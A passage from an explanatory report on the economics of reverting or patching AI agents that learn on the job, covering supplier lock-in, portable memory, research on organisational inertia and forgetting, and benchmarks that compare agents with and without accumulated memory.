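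Some of the ties that Narayanan and Kapur describe do not depend on stored learning. Staff become skilled at using one product and may lose the ability to do the work without it. When buyers can't easily judge the quality of writing or advice, they tend to stay with a supplier they trust. People can also grow attached to a model's manner, as they did with GPT-4o. A company could therefore move every note its agent had written and still find it hard to switch suppliers.

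Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the opposing case in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that people stay with a bank or a payroll system largely because leaving is a chore. Someone has to transfer the records, update recurring payments and check that everything still works. AI agents are suited to these tasks because the tasks have clear tests of success. An agent could convert the data, test the connections and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one was stable. As agents become cheaper, the cost of switching would approach zero.

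The CMA partly agrees. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), it expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of changing cloud provider, "at least to a degree".

Catalini and colleagues accept that lock-in will survive where a customer's partners refuse to move with it, or where the supplier holds context that the customer cannot export. Their example of such context, a unique history of interactions that trains a better model, is very close to on-the-job learning. A customer can export that learning if the system stores it in a folder of notes, which an agent can copy to a rival's system, but not if it is stored in the supplier's weights.

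The customer could ask the old system to write instructions for its successor, although some skills may be lost in the transfer. Patel compares this to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries to play and then leaves notes for the next, but no student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

In late 2026, AI systems stored most of what they learned on the job in text memory, so the lock-in this created was probably modest. Lock-in would become much stronger if suppliers began to update weights separately for each customer.

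### How reverting differs from switching

Klemperer's theory deals with customers who change supplier, so applying it to reversion is an inference. Reverting is like switching to an older product from the same supplier. The customer loses what its system has learned whether it reverts or changes supplier, but a new supplier gains business and so has a reason to offer a discount and help with the move. When a supplier reverts a customer's system, no rival gains a sale, so no rival offers to make up the loss.

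In the two-year example, suppose the supplier discovers a fault at the start of the second year and restores the copy from the first day, erasing learning worth $3,000. The restored agent is no better than a rival's fresh one, so the supplier has to cut its price from $13,000 to $10,000. The customer loses $3,000 of learning but pays $3,000 less, so the supplier bears the whole loss.

If the supplier had been charging only $11,000, perhaps because of a contract, reverting would cost the supplier $1,000 and the customer $2,000. In this more usual case, neither has a reason to insist on reverting unless the fault costs them more than reverting would. When the supplier already charges for the full value of the learning, the customer loses nothing from a reversion that removes the fault, but the supplier has a strong reason to patch the system instead.

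The supplier has an additional reason to patch rather than revert. Reverting erases the learning that kept the customer from leaving, just after a fault has given the customer a reason to look elsewhere. A supplier that runs one shared model for many customers might therefore be less willing to revert than one would expect from its share of the lost work. Even if the customers do all the relearning, the supplier loses the higher price that the old learning allowed it to charge.

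Even with lock-in, a supplier bears the cost of some faults. If the fault costs the customer $1,000 in the second year, the customer will pay only $12,000 before it moves to a rival's clean agent, so the supplier would gain by spending up to $1,000 on a repair. A reputation for leaving faults in place could also put off new customers. But harm to outsiders, or harm the customer hasn't noticed, does not reduce what the customer will pay.

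### Lock-in and the effort to prevent harm

How easily a customer can leave a vendor may affect whether the customer notices a fault. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI vendor and a company that uses its system. Both know how risky the system is. The vendor decides how much to reduce the risk, and the company then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring can produce evidence of harm, which helps the company recover some of its losses and lets a regulator penalise the vendor.

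A company that can't credibly threaten to leave recovers less, so it has less reason to monitor. Less monitoring means less evidence and lower expected penalties, so the vendor does less to prevent harm. The model expresses the share of its losses that the company can recover, once it has evidence, as

δ/(1 + s)

where δ is the share it could recover if switching were free and *s* is the switching cost. Evidence appears with probability

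1 − e^(−αt − βm)

where *t* is how open the vendor makes the system to inspection, *m* is how much the company monitors it, and α and β set how much each contributes. The vendor makes the system only as open as buyers require, because further openness costs money and exposes it to more penalties. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance: the vendor meets every visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

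In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. The paper reports results for switching costs of 1 and 9, and its equations also give the results for the two extremes.

| Switching cost *s* | Vendor's reduction in the chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 percentage points | 21% |
| 1 | 33 percentage points | 27% |
| 9 | 23 percentage points | 37% |
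| Unlimited | 18 percentage points | 42% |

Burnat and Davidson argue that lock-in adds to the harm but is not its only cause. Even when switching is free, a 21 per cent chance of harm remains because the vendor pays only when someone has evidence. That is half the chance when the switching cost is unlimited. In their example, strong enough independent audits remove the harm entirely at any level of lock-in, because they produce evidence without relying on the customer.

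The figures are illustrative, and the model covers one vendor at one moment. It leaves out rival vendors and the vendor's reputation, both of which would push the vendor to prevent more harm. It also doesn't distinguish a patch from a reversion, so it can help predict how hard a vendor will try to prevent harm, but not which method the vendor will use.

The model also treats the switching cost as fixed. If on-the-job learning raises that cost every month, the same reasoning implies that customers will monitor their systems less closely over time. That would be a problem for systems whose behaviour drifts slowly, because their faults grow with age. But a company that gives its agent more work over time has more to lose from a fault, and in the model greater exposure to harm leads to more monitoring.

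### What portable memory would change

Memory is portable if a customer can take it to another supplier and still benefit from it. In the two-year example, a customer who could move all $3,000 worth of learning to the rival's agent would pay no more than $10,000 in the second year. Without the later mark-up, the supplier would have no reason to offer a discount in the first year.

Portability could make reverting easier too. If another company's model can make good use of an agent's notes, an earlier version of the same agent probably can as well, provided the notes do not contain the fault. The supplier would also have less to fear from a reversion, because what the agent had learned would no longer keep the customer from leaving. In Burnat and Davidson's example, reducing the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the expected harm by about 27 per cent.

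Suppliers may not offer portability willingly. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) models the market for personalised AI memory (stored information about how a particular person makes decisions). In the model, portability brings the platform no extra revenue and makes it easier for the user to leave, so an established platform has no reason to provide it.

Some suppliers nevertheless make their agents' memory at least partly portable. Anthropic lets developers export their agents' memory files, which may help it win customers who worry about lock-in. But the exported memory may not work in another system, and Chen and colleagues count memory as functionally portable only to the extent that it keeps its value in the new system.

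Governments have already acted against similar barriers in cloud computing. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* explains that the EU's Data Act limits what providers may charge a departing customer to the costs directly linked to the switch. In March 2026, after talks with the CMA, AWS and Microsoft set out plans to remove data-transfer fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days. Similar rules would do little for an agent's text memory, because notes are small and cheap to transfer, and getting another model to use them equally well is likely to be harder.

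*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) gives a further reason for such rules. A company whose AI system remembers every conversation can cite the record in a dispute, while the user may have no comparable record. Dorri and Zwick propose that the resulting social harms will be smaller where the law enforces portability and deletion, but they did not test this.

Chen and colleagues show that portability can reduce the future supply of memory, even though copying a memory costs nothing. People's preferences change, so a memory of them goes out of date unless the person provides feedback and the platform does the engineering work to update it. If more businesses use the memory, the person faces a greater risk that someone will use it to imitate or exploit them, and may stop providing feedback.

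In the simplest version, the person receives no payment when others use the memory. Wider use then reduces the amount of new memory if

k_S λ > k_P (1 − 2n)

where *n* is the share of potential buyers who use the memory, λ is the harm to the person from each use, and *k*_S and *k*_P measure how effectively the person and the platform keep the memory current. The right-hand side shrinks as *n* grows because the platform has to lower its price to reach more buyers. If the person and the platform are equally effective and λ is 0.3, wider use increases the supply of new memory until 35 per cent of buyers have it, and reduces the supply after that. This holds only while the person still benefits enough from the memory to keep contributing.

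The result applies most directly to personal assistants whose memories many businesses might want to use. It matters less to a company that moves its support agent's notes from one supplier to another, since the move doesn't necessarily increase the number of businesses using the notes. The economic model also excludes learning stored in an AI system's weights, because nobody can separate that learning from the system and transfer it.

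Paying people for each use of their memory would not always solve the problem. If the money comes out of the platform's earnings, the platform has less reason to invest in keeping the memory current. In the basic version of the model, the payment increases the supply only if the person's feedback is more effective than the platform's engineering.

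## What research on organisations shows about inertia and lost experience

A company can export its agent's notes, but much of what the company itself has learned is unwritten. This experience lies in the habits of its staff and the procedures they follow, and it makes organisations hard to change and harder to change back. Sociologists and economists have offered several explanations for this, and in a few industries they have also measured how quickly experience fades.

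### Why older organisations change less

Structural inertia is the tendency of established organisations to change more slowly than their surroundings. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the best-known explanation in 1984. Customers and investors prefer organisations that deliver the same quality every time and can account for their decisions. To do that, an organisation has to repeat the same procedures, so its structure has to stay much the same. Organisations that keep reorganising are less reliable and more likely to fail, so the survivors are mostly those that resist change. This resistance grows as an organisation ages and its procedures settle.

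Hannan and Freeman added that changing the core of an organisation, such as its mission or basic technology, makes it resemble a new one. Its staff have to learn new roles, and for a while it faces the high risk of failure that new organisations face. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the period after a reversion, when the restored agent works less well than the one it replaced.

The rest of the theory fits AI less well. An agent that learns on the job changes every day, which is nearly the opposite of inertia. Any inertia would lie with the company that owns the agent, because the company's customers expect the same answers this week as last. The theory also covers all changes, including patches, so inertia favours patching only when the patch disturbs the work less than reverting would.

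### Skill that lives in routines

Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, described firms through their routines, their regular ways of getting things done. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005) called routines repositories of an organisation's capabilities. An organisation remembers a routine largely by using it. A procedure that nobody has carried out for five years may survive in a manual, but the people who could do it well have left or lost practice.

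Routines can also outlast the people who created them. In their review *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) explain that a routine passes on the lesson of an experience without the history behind it. A new employee might learn that large orders need two signatures without hearing about the fraud that led to the rule. Removing an old routine is therefore risky, because people may no longer remember what it prevents.

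An agent's text memory has the same weakness if it records rules without reasons. The forgotten line in Illingworth's memory file, which excluded anything not peer-reviewed, was such a rule. But a note doesn't fade from lack of use. The agent can read it as easily after five years as on the first day, even if the business it describes has changed.

Learning stored in weights is closer to a human skill, because it is visible only in what the system does. However, a checkpoint preserves that learning exactly, while a manual can record a team's skills only in part.

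### How success can trap an organisation

Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which an organisation keeps using an inferior procedure because it has become good at it. Suppose a support team resolves 68 per cent of complaints with its old procedure, which can resolve at most 70 per cent. A new procedure would start at 55 per cent but could reach 85 with practice. If the team always chooses the procedure that works better today, it will keep using the old one and never get enough practice with the new one to see its advantage.

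Their own example is software. Organisations learn which programs to use while they are also getting better at using the programs they already have. A comparison of results therefore partly reflects how much practice the organisation has had with each program, not just which program is better.

A manager deciding whether to revert an agent could make the same mistake. In its first week, a clean restored copy will probably do worse than the faulty agent, even if it would be the better choice over a year. Adding up the costs over the whole period, as in the patch-or-revert model, avoids this competency trap. In that model, patching is the better choice at week 26 because it is cheaper. A manager caught in the trap might patch even when reverting would be cheaper.

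Levitt and March say that an existing routine is unlikely to survive if the alternative is much better, and that the trap is less of a danger when an organisation improves quickly at a new routine. A serious fault in an AI system would make the clean copy's advantage easier to see. If the copy could also relearn quickly from saved work logs, it might catch up before the manager lost patience.

Organisations can also overvalue what they have learned. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have mistaken what caused the result. When times are so good that almost any routine succeeds, an organisation becomes committed to the routines it happened to adopt early. Some of the clutter in an agent's notes may build up this way during a good year, and an owner who counts it as valuable will overestimate the cost of reverting.

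How people explain failure can add to this bias. When a policy fails, according to Levitt and March, its advocates tend to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. A team whose patches keep failing may therefore decide that it needs a better patch. New leaders usually judge earlier results more harshly than their predecessors did, so reverting may be easier after a change of management.

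A long series of patches has its own drawback. Levitt and March warn that organisations that make frequent changes alter a situation before they have understood it, and that random drift is the likely result. The problem would be worse for an agent that also rewrites its own notes, because the owner could not easily tell which change had caused which effect. An old checkpoint is useful even if the owner never restores it, because it gives staff a fixed version to compare with the current one.

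### Increasing returns in politics

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, comes closest to the claim that reverting costs more as a system ages. Pierson uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because the cost of leaving the path rises. The term is often used more broadly, to mean only that the past affects the present.

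Pierson illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but the proportions stabilise as the urn fills. The first draw raises one colour's share from a half to two-thirds. If the urn later held 50 balls of each colour, it would take 50 more of one colour to produce the same shift.

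The economist Brian Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns in technology, and Pierson finds them in political institutions too. AI systems have counterparts to these sources, but reverting a system affects some of those counterparts more than others.

| Source | How it works in institutions and technologies | Counterpart in an AI system | Effect of a reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | A large initial investment pays off only with continued use | Connecting the agent to company databases and writing its instructions | Mostly survives, if the old version still fits the connections |
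| Learning effects | People get better at using a complex system and find ways to improve it | The agent's on-the-job learning | Everything after the checkpoint goes |
| Coordination effects | An option becomes more useful as others adopt it | Staff and other software rely on the form of the agent's output | May break the links |
| Adaptive expectations | People back the option they expect others to back | Departments plan their work around an agent they expect to stay | Plans may need revision |

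Pierson separates these effects from sunk costs, which are past spending that nobody can recover and that should not affect a decision. Past investment matters when it still produces benefits that a change would destroy. An owner who keeps a faulty agent because teaching it cost $50,000 is reasoning badly, but may be right to keep it because it will do better work next month.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a serious objection to such arguments in 1995. They argued that it makes little sense to call a result inefficient if people chose as well as they could with the information they had. In their view, only avoidable mistakes matter, and markets make those rare because investors can profit by backing an option that pays off later. Pierson accepts that the argument has considerable merit for firms choosing a technology. It is weaker when the benefits go to people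 other than the investor, and Pierson thinks it has little force in politics. A failing institution seldom has competitors that can replace it, and officials often can't tell which part of a complicated system has failed. Officials also have short time horizons, and political rules usually favour the status quo.

Whether an AI system resembles Pierson's institutions therefore depends partly on who runs it. A retailer with many competitors would lose sales if its support agent kept a serious fault, and it can plan ahead by saving dated checkpoints. An agent that assesses benefit claims for a government department is closer to Pierson's cases, because claimants can't take their claims elsewhere and errors may take years to surface. The manager who would be held responsible for the disruption of reverting the agent may have left the job before the full harm from its errors appears.

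Pierson gives clearer evidence that organisations last than of why they do. The political scientist Theda Skocpol tracked American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. This could be because leaving became harder over time, or because members still liked what the associations offered.

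### How quickly experience fades

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard measured how long learning lasted at the aircraft maker Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. The data covered the hours that Lockheed's workers spent on almost every plane. The hours fell to 226,000 for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had needed. They then rose again, even though the total number of planes built kept growing.

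An ordinary learning curve can't explain that rise, because it assumes that a firm keeps all its experience. Benkard instead used an equation that lets experience fade:

E_t = δE_{t−1} + q_{t−1}

Here *E*_t is the firm's experience in month *t*, *q*_{t−1} is the number of planes it built the month before, and δ is the share of experience it keeps from one month to the next. The best estimate of δ was 0.96, so about 61 per cent of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end. Allowing for this loss cut the squared error of the ordinary learning curve by more than three-quarters.

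Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. When a manufacturer lays off workers in a slump, it often can't rehire the same people later and has to train new ones. A union agreement made the disruption at Lockheed worse because it let senior workers move into vacant posts or displace junior colleagues. One opening could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs.

Benkard also tested whether a strike, the price of materials or the difficulty of building several models at once could explain the rise in hours, but none explained it as well as lost experience. The data cover only one product at one company, and they don't show how much of the loss came from people leaving and how much from people forgetting.

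Experience seems to have faded faster in other workplaces than at Lockheed. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who introduced the equation in 1990, found that it also faded in American shipyards during the Second World War. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple tracked 36 Pennsylvania pizza stores weekly for a year and a half and found that the cost of making a pizza fell as the stores gained experience. According to Benkard, the estimates from both studies implied a much faster loss than Lockheed's but were less precise. All three industries rely on manual work and have high staff turnover, and Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry where learning occurs.

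As with an agent whose knowledge goes out of date, fading puts a ceiling on how much experience there is to lose. If a firm builds the same number of planes every month, its experience levels off at

E = q/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.96, experience grows towards a ceiling of 25 months' worth of output, taking about 17 months to get halfway and nearly five years to reach 90 per cent. In the patch-or-revert model, where a tenth of the agent's knowledge goes out of date each week, the weekly benefit gets halfway to its ceiling in seven weeks. If an agent's learning faded as slowly as Lockheed's, the cost of reverting to its first day could keep rising for years.

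An agent could keep its experience longer than an aircraft factory does, because it doesn't lose workers to resignations and layoffs. But it can lose experience in other ways, such as the careless rewriting of notes that Zhang and colleagues observed. The aircraft figures therefore don't predict how fast an agent will forget, but they show why an owner needs to know that rate before assuming that an older agent has more experience to lose.

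Benkard also found that when Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, only about 70 per cent of its experience with the earlier models carried over. The first plane of the new type needed about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old type would have. An AI owner who could carry over 70 per cent of the value of an agent's learning at week 26 would fall between the two thresholds in the patch-or-revert model, where reverting would be better for society but the owner would still patch.

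Industry executives told Benkard that interruptions to production can reduce productivity, even when they are meant to improve it, because they disrupt workers' routines. Aircraft makers therefore keep their existing processes as long as they can. The owner of a learning agent would have a similar reason to prefer a patch that leaves most of the agent's work unchanged.

### What a firm loses with one worker

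Patel compares replacing an AI that has learned on the job to replacing an experienced employee. The cost of replacing such an employee is hard to measure because people often leave when a firm is already in trouble. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. If a firm could immediately hire someone just as good, a death would not affect the remaining staff's pay.

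After a worker died, their coworkers' wages rose on average, and the coworkers became more likely to stay with the firm. The raises were concentrated among people in the same occupation as the worker who had died, which suggests that firms were paying more to keep the people best able to take over the work. Jäger and colleagues concluded that replacing an existing worker is expensive. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining found that the effects lasted for several years.

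Jäger and Heining (2022) reported in another version of their paper that losing a worker cost firms more when the worker's skills were specialised and when there were few suitable people to hire. When a highly skilled or specialised worker died, the wages of colleagues in other occupations fell, presumably because their work depended on that person. An agent that has mastered unusual work may be costly to revert for the same reason, and the staff who rely on it would share the loss.

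According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2017), many studies have found that workers who lose their jobs earn less for years afterwards. This fits the idea that some skills are valuable only at the firm where the worker learned them.

These findings support the idea that experience of a particular workplace has value, but they don't give a figure for the cost of reverting an AI system. The cost of replacing a worker includes finding and hiring someone, while a restored checkpoint is available at once and already has its general skills. Wage changes also don't directly measure the work a firm has lost.

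A reversion could be worse than losing a worker in one respect. When an employee dies, colleagues who know the job can cover for them and train the replacement. But if many copies of an agent share one memory or one set of weights, a reversion removes the same learning from all of them at once.

### The saved copy

An institution has no saved copy of its earlier state. A government can repeal a reform and restore the old law word for word, but it can't bring back the officials who knew how to apply that law or the public's old habits. It has to build something new that resembles the old arrangement, and the longer it waits, the fewer people remember how that arrangement worked.

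The owner of an AI system can save a checkpoint, which is an exact copy of the system at that time. If the owner keeps the checkpoint and the means to run it, restoring it is as easy after five years as after five days. But the owner loses more by going back as the system learns more on the job.

Reverting an AI agent becomes harder partly because the organisation adapts to it. Staff learn which of the agent's answers they need to check, managers move people to other work, and other departments write procedures that depend on the agent's reports. A checkpoint doesn't contain these changes, so restoring an earlier one doesn't undo them.

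Suppose that each employee needs five hours, at $50 an hour, to readjust to the restored agent. With 40 employees, that adds $10,000 to the cost of reverting. Carrying over the agent's learning would not reduce this cost, because it comes from the employees' own learning. With 160 employees, reverting would cost society $45,000, the same as patching in the earlier example, even if everything the agent had learned carried over. For the firm, which bears half the harm, the two costs would be equal with 80 employees.

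A patch can also force people to change their habits, so only the readjustment that reverting requires beyond that counts against reverting. This extra readjustment may be very small if the old version accepts the same requests and produces reports in the same form.

### Why the comparison may fail

Much of an institution's resistance to change comes from people with something to lose. Levitt and March note that organisational structures create advocates for routines, because people tend to defend the policies they are responsible for. Software has no career at stake, and an engineer can delete an agent's notes or restore a checkpoint without persuading the current version to agree.

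People at the company may still resist reverting the agent. A team that has spent a year teaching it may see a reversion as a judgment on its work, and the manager who approved the agent may prefer a repair that attracts less attention. But their resistance depends on how the company assigns responsibility, which the company can change. For example, it could give the decision to someone who had no part in teaching the agent.

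Software is also easy to copy, so an owner can run old and new versions side by side. This is the strongest objection to comparing AI systems with institutions, because it challenges the premise that reverting is hard. A ministry can't easily keep a decade-old version of itself running alongside the current one, but a company can restore a clean copy of its agent and let it learn from the same cases while the current agent continues to serve customers.

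In the patch-or-revert model, if the clean copy learned at the usual pace for *s* weeks before taking over, the learning lost would fall from *L*(*t*) to

L(t)e^(−ks)

If the agent is 26 weeks old when the clean copy starts, seven weeks of this preparation would cut the loss from $92,600 to about $46,000. After just over eight weeks, reverting would cost society no more than patching, not counting the cost of running two agents or any harm in the meantime.

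That harm may be large, since the faulty agent is still working. Spread evenly over a year, the $200,000 of harm in the example would come to about $31,000 in eight weeks. The company would need a temporary patch, such as a filter that blocks unauthorised refunds, while the clean copy caught up. It would also have to keep the clean copy from learning the fault from the same cases. Running the versions side by side therefore works best for faults that staff can recognise and contain. It would help little with a slow drift that nobody can describe precisely, because staff would not know what to filter out.

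## Experiments that compare agents with and without their accumulated learning

A company can run a clean copy of its agent alongside the current one, give both the same cases, and compare their work. Researchers make a similar comparison by giving an agent a series of related tasks and letting it keep its notes or conversation history throughout. They then repeat the series with the same agent, starting each task with that material erased. The difference between the two scores shows how much the accumulated state helped.

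Wiping an agent's memory would leave its owner with the version that lacks the accumulated learning. The difference between the two versions therefore also estimates how much work quality would fall on the first day after a full wipe, which could only be assumed in the patch-or-revert model.

### Measuring gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call this difference gain:

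gain = score with accumulated state − score without it

A hard task lowers an agent's score both with and without its accumulated learning, so comparing the two scores largely removes the effect of difficulty. It also removes the effect of the model's general ability. A strong model can score highly without having learned anything on the job, in which case the difference between its scores is zero and its owner would lose nothing by resetting it.

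To compare different kinds of work, Asawa and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain:

(R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

Here *R*_with and *R*_without are the agent's total scores over a series of tasks, and *R*_max is the highest possible total. The denominator is the most the agent could have improved.

In one series, agents forecast a furniture retailer's sales 12 times, and a perfect forecast earned one point. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 9.573 with its accumulated state and 5.036 without it. The gain of 4.537 points was 65.1 per cent of its headroom, the 6.964 points between its score without that state and a perfect 12.

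An owner considering reverting would want to compare the gain with the agent's current performance instead. Wiping this agent would remove 4.537 of its 9.573 points, or 47 per cent of its score. Even that percentage may be too low for an experienced agent, because the total includes the first forecast, made before the agent had learned anything.

The gain from memory also depends on what the agent can find out without it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) separates cases where only memory holds the answer from cases where the agent can look it up, which experiments often mix. In the paper's example of a user who asks an agent to book "my usual airline", the agent can only guess without a stored note. But if the user asks where a meeting is and the agent can check an official calendar, a stored note adds nothing if it is correct and can only do harm if it is outdated. A company that gives its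 agent good access to current records therefore loses less if the agent's memory is wiped.

### Results from six kinds of work

The benchmark that Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026 contains 301 problems in six series. Each series has a hidden pattern that a model could not have learned in training, so an agent has to discover it on the job. At least two of the researchers reviewed every series. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether earlier problems taught something useful for later ones, and whether an agent's results should visibly improve. Each specialist spent about two hours per round of checks.

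The researchers tested 12 systems, which combined five models with six ways of keeping experience. The simplest method left the whole conversation in the model's context. In another, the model kept a notepad and rewrote it as it went. A program called Mem0 extracted memories and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step. Another program, ACE, updated a playbook after every problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each worked in a single long conversation, which they condensed when it grew too long. Every system except Codex went through each series five times.

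Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation in context had the highest average normalised gain, 25.4 per cent. The table gives its results for each kind of work, calculated from the published totals, and how many systems did worse with their accumulated state than without it.

| Work | Problems | What an agent can learn | Normalised gain | Share of score lost in a wipe | Systems with negative gain, out of 12 |
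|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows for each product and city | 71% | 48% | 0 |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | What its obscure tables and codes mean | 25% | 56% | 0 |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% | 46% | 0 |
| Fixing software | 19 | Where to find and test the relevant code | 23% | 28% | 4 |
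| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | Which factors matter across five studies | 7% | 24% | 7 |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% | 7% | 5 |

Sales forecasting raises the average considerably. Without it, the best system would have captured only about 16 per cent of its headroom.

Claude Code did best on the database, where its score rose from 8.2 to 22.1 out of 40, a normalised gain of 43.6 per cent. An agent scored higher on this task if it answered correctly after fewer exploratory queries, so the losses from a wipe would include speed.

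The agents missed many available lessons. No system worked out the pattern behind the survival data. In one run, an agent gave the same default estimates for 28 of 36 groups of patients, although it had seen evidence about them in earlier studies. In another run, an agent learned that its sales forecast had scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York. It then predicted flat sales for the next five years, and its score fell to 0.936. In the next round, it predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year for the same bed.

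These results probably overstate how much an average agent would lose, because Asawa and colleagues chose work with a pattern to discover and plenty of room for improvement. But the series are short, and an agent that has worked in one company for months has had far more chances to learn than one that has made 12 forecasts.

### Full histories and memory systems

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the whole conversation worked better than using a dedicated memory system. ACE, one such system, had a normalised gain of 8.6 per cent and cost $62.80 for an average run. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, had a gain of 16.4 per cent with its full conversation and cost $7.60.

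The comparison was closer when both methods used the same model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 reached 20.2 per cent and the full conversation 20.1. Revised results on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, later put Mem0 ahead, at 22.4 per cent against 18.9. The best gain fell slightly to 24.1 per cent, with Claude Code and the original leader tied. Keeping the full history is therefore a strong and simple method, but not always the best one.

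In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. The newest model among them, Claude Opus 4.7, dated from April, while Snorkel AI's other benchmarks included much newer models.

Keeping a full history also becomes impractical over months of work, because it eventually outgrows the context. The owner then has to rely on notes or summaries, and the agent has to find the right ones. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) draws lessons from Anthropic's research on agent memory and from Continual-ARC, a benchmark of learning from experience. In one case, an agent had stored a rule for every puzzle that came back, but its software selected only six memories before the agent saw the puzzle. The right rule was among them in 40 of the 154 cases where it would have helped. If an agent can't find most of what it has stored, wiping its memory destroys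 little of value.

Better instructions can make the same kind of memory more useful. Lorica reports that an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when researchers told it more explicitly how to read, test and save its notes. Poor set-up may therefore explain some of the low gains from memory, and a company that improved its agent's instructions would also lose more by wiping the agent.

### Work that repeats

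An agent can reuse what it has learned only if later work resembles earlier work. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of task series in coding, research and language. In one, the researchers designed later tasks to reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the other, they did not ensure any such connection.

The connected series showed much more clearly which memory designs helped agents learn. In the unconnected series and on separate test tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse. Two agents of the same age can therefore lose very different amounts when they are reverted. A support agent that answers the same 50 questions every week would lose more from a wipe than a research agent that gets a new subject each time.

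*ContinualSkillBench* also used related tasks, 100 in each of five fields. It found that agents generally did better when they worked through the tasks in order, but the improvement varied greatly between models and fields.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the largest set of realistic tasks. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all levels and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

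The exam's main comparison measured the effect of giving agents feedback after a failure and letting them try again. Completion rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. Agents kept their accumulated state in both conditions, so the improvement came from the feedback and the second attempt. An owner can't use this result to estimate how much performance an agent would lose in a wipe.

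### When agents did worse with their learning

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, systems performed worse with memory than without it in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task. Seven of these losses were more than twice their standard error, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain them, although the researchers ran the version without memory only once.

The biggest drop in performance was in poker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 with a notepad. It won 340 with its full conversation in context, so the drop came from the notes and not from poker itself.

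*SCLATE* (2026) found no such harm in tests of ten models over 346 rounds. Every model scored higher with each form of memory than with none. Adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in memory helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

The type of work may explain much of this difference. Every negative gain in the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues came from software repair, survival estimates or poker. A poker player who loses a hand through bad luck can draw the wrong lesson, and a biased medical study can also mislead. The meaning of a database column, by contrast, is a fact that an agent can check. If this explanation is right, an owner has more reason to doubt notes that interpret results than notes that record facts.

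### Outdated memories

Several experiments have measured how much outdated memories reduce an agent's success. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for each kind of task. After they changed which tools worked, an agent that kept every old memory active succeeded 21.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.9 per cent for an agent with no memory. The results were almost the same when a similar agent worked with real computer files, at 20.3 and 29.8 per cent.

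Overwriting old entries did not help in the first test, and the agent that did so also scored 21.0 per cent. It saved a new entry only after a success, so it had nothing new to save while it kept trying the old tool and failing. An agent whose memory withdrew entries once new evidence contradicted them scored 95.0 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues show that memory is worse than none when

ξη > b

where ξ is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the chance that it then follows the entry, and *b* is the benefit it gets from memories that are still correct. If an agent retrieves outdated entries in 60 per cent of cases and follows half of them, it makes an extra error in 30 per cent of cases. A full wipe would improve its work unless its correct memories prevented at least that many errors.

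Simple programs made the choices in these two tests, so the percentages show how the problem arises but not how often it would affect a language model. Experiments with language models suggest that the frequency varies widely. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3 both answered all 74 questions correctly from up-to-date facts. When the researchers included obsolete facts in the same amount of material, Qwen2.5 gave the outdated answer to 41 questions and Qwen3 to nine.

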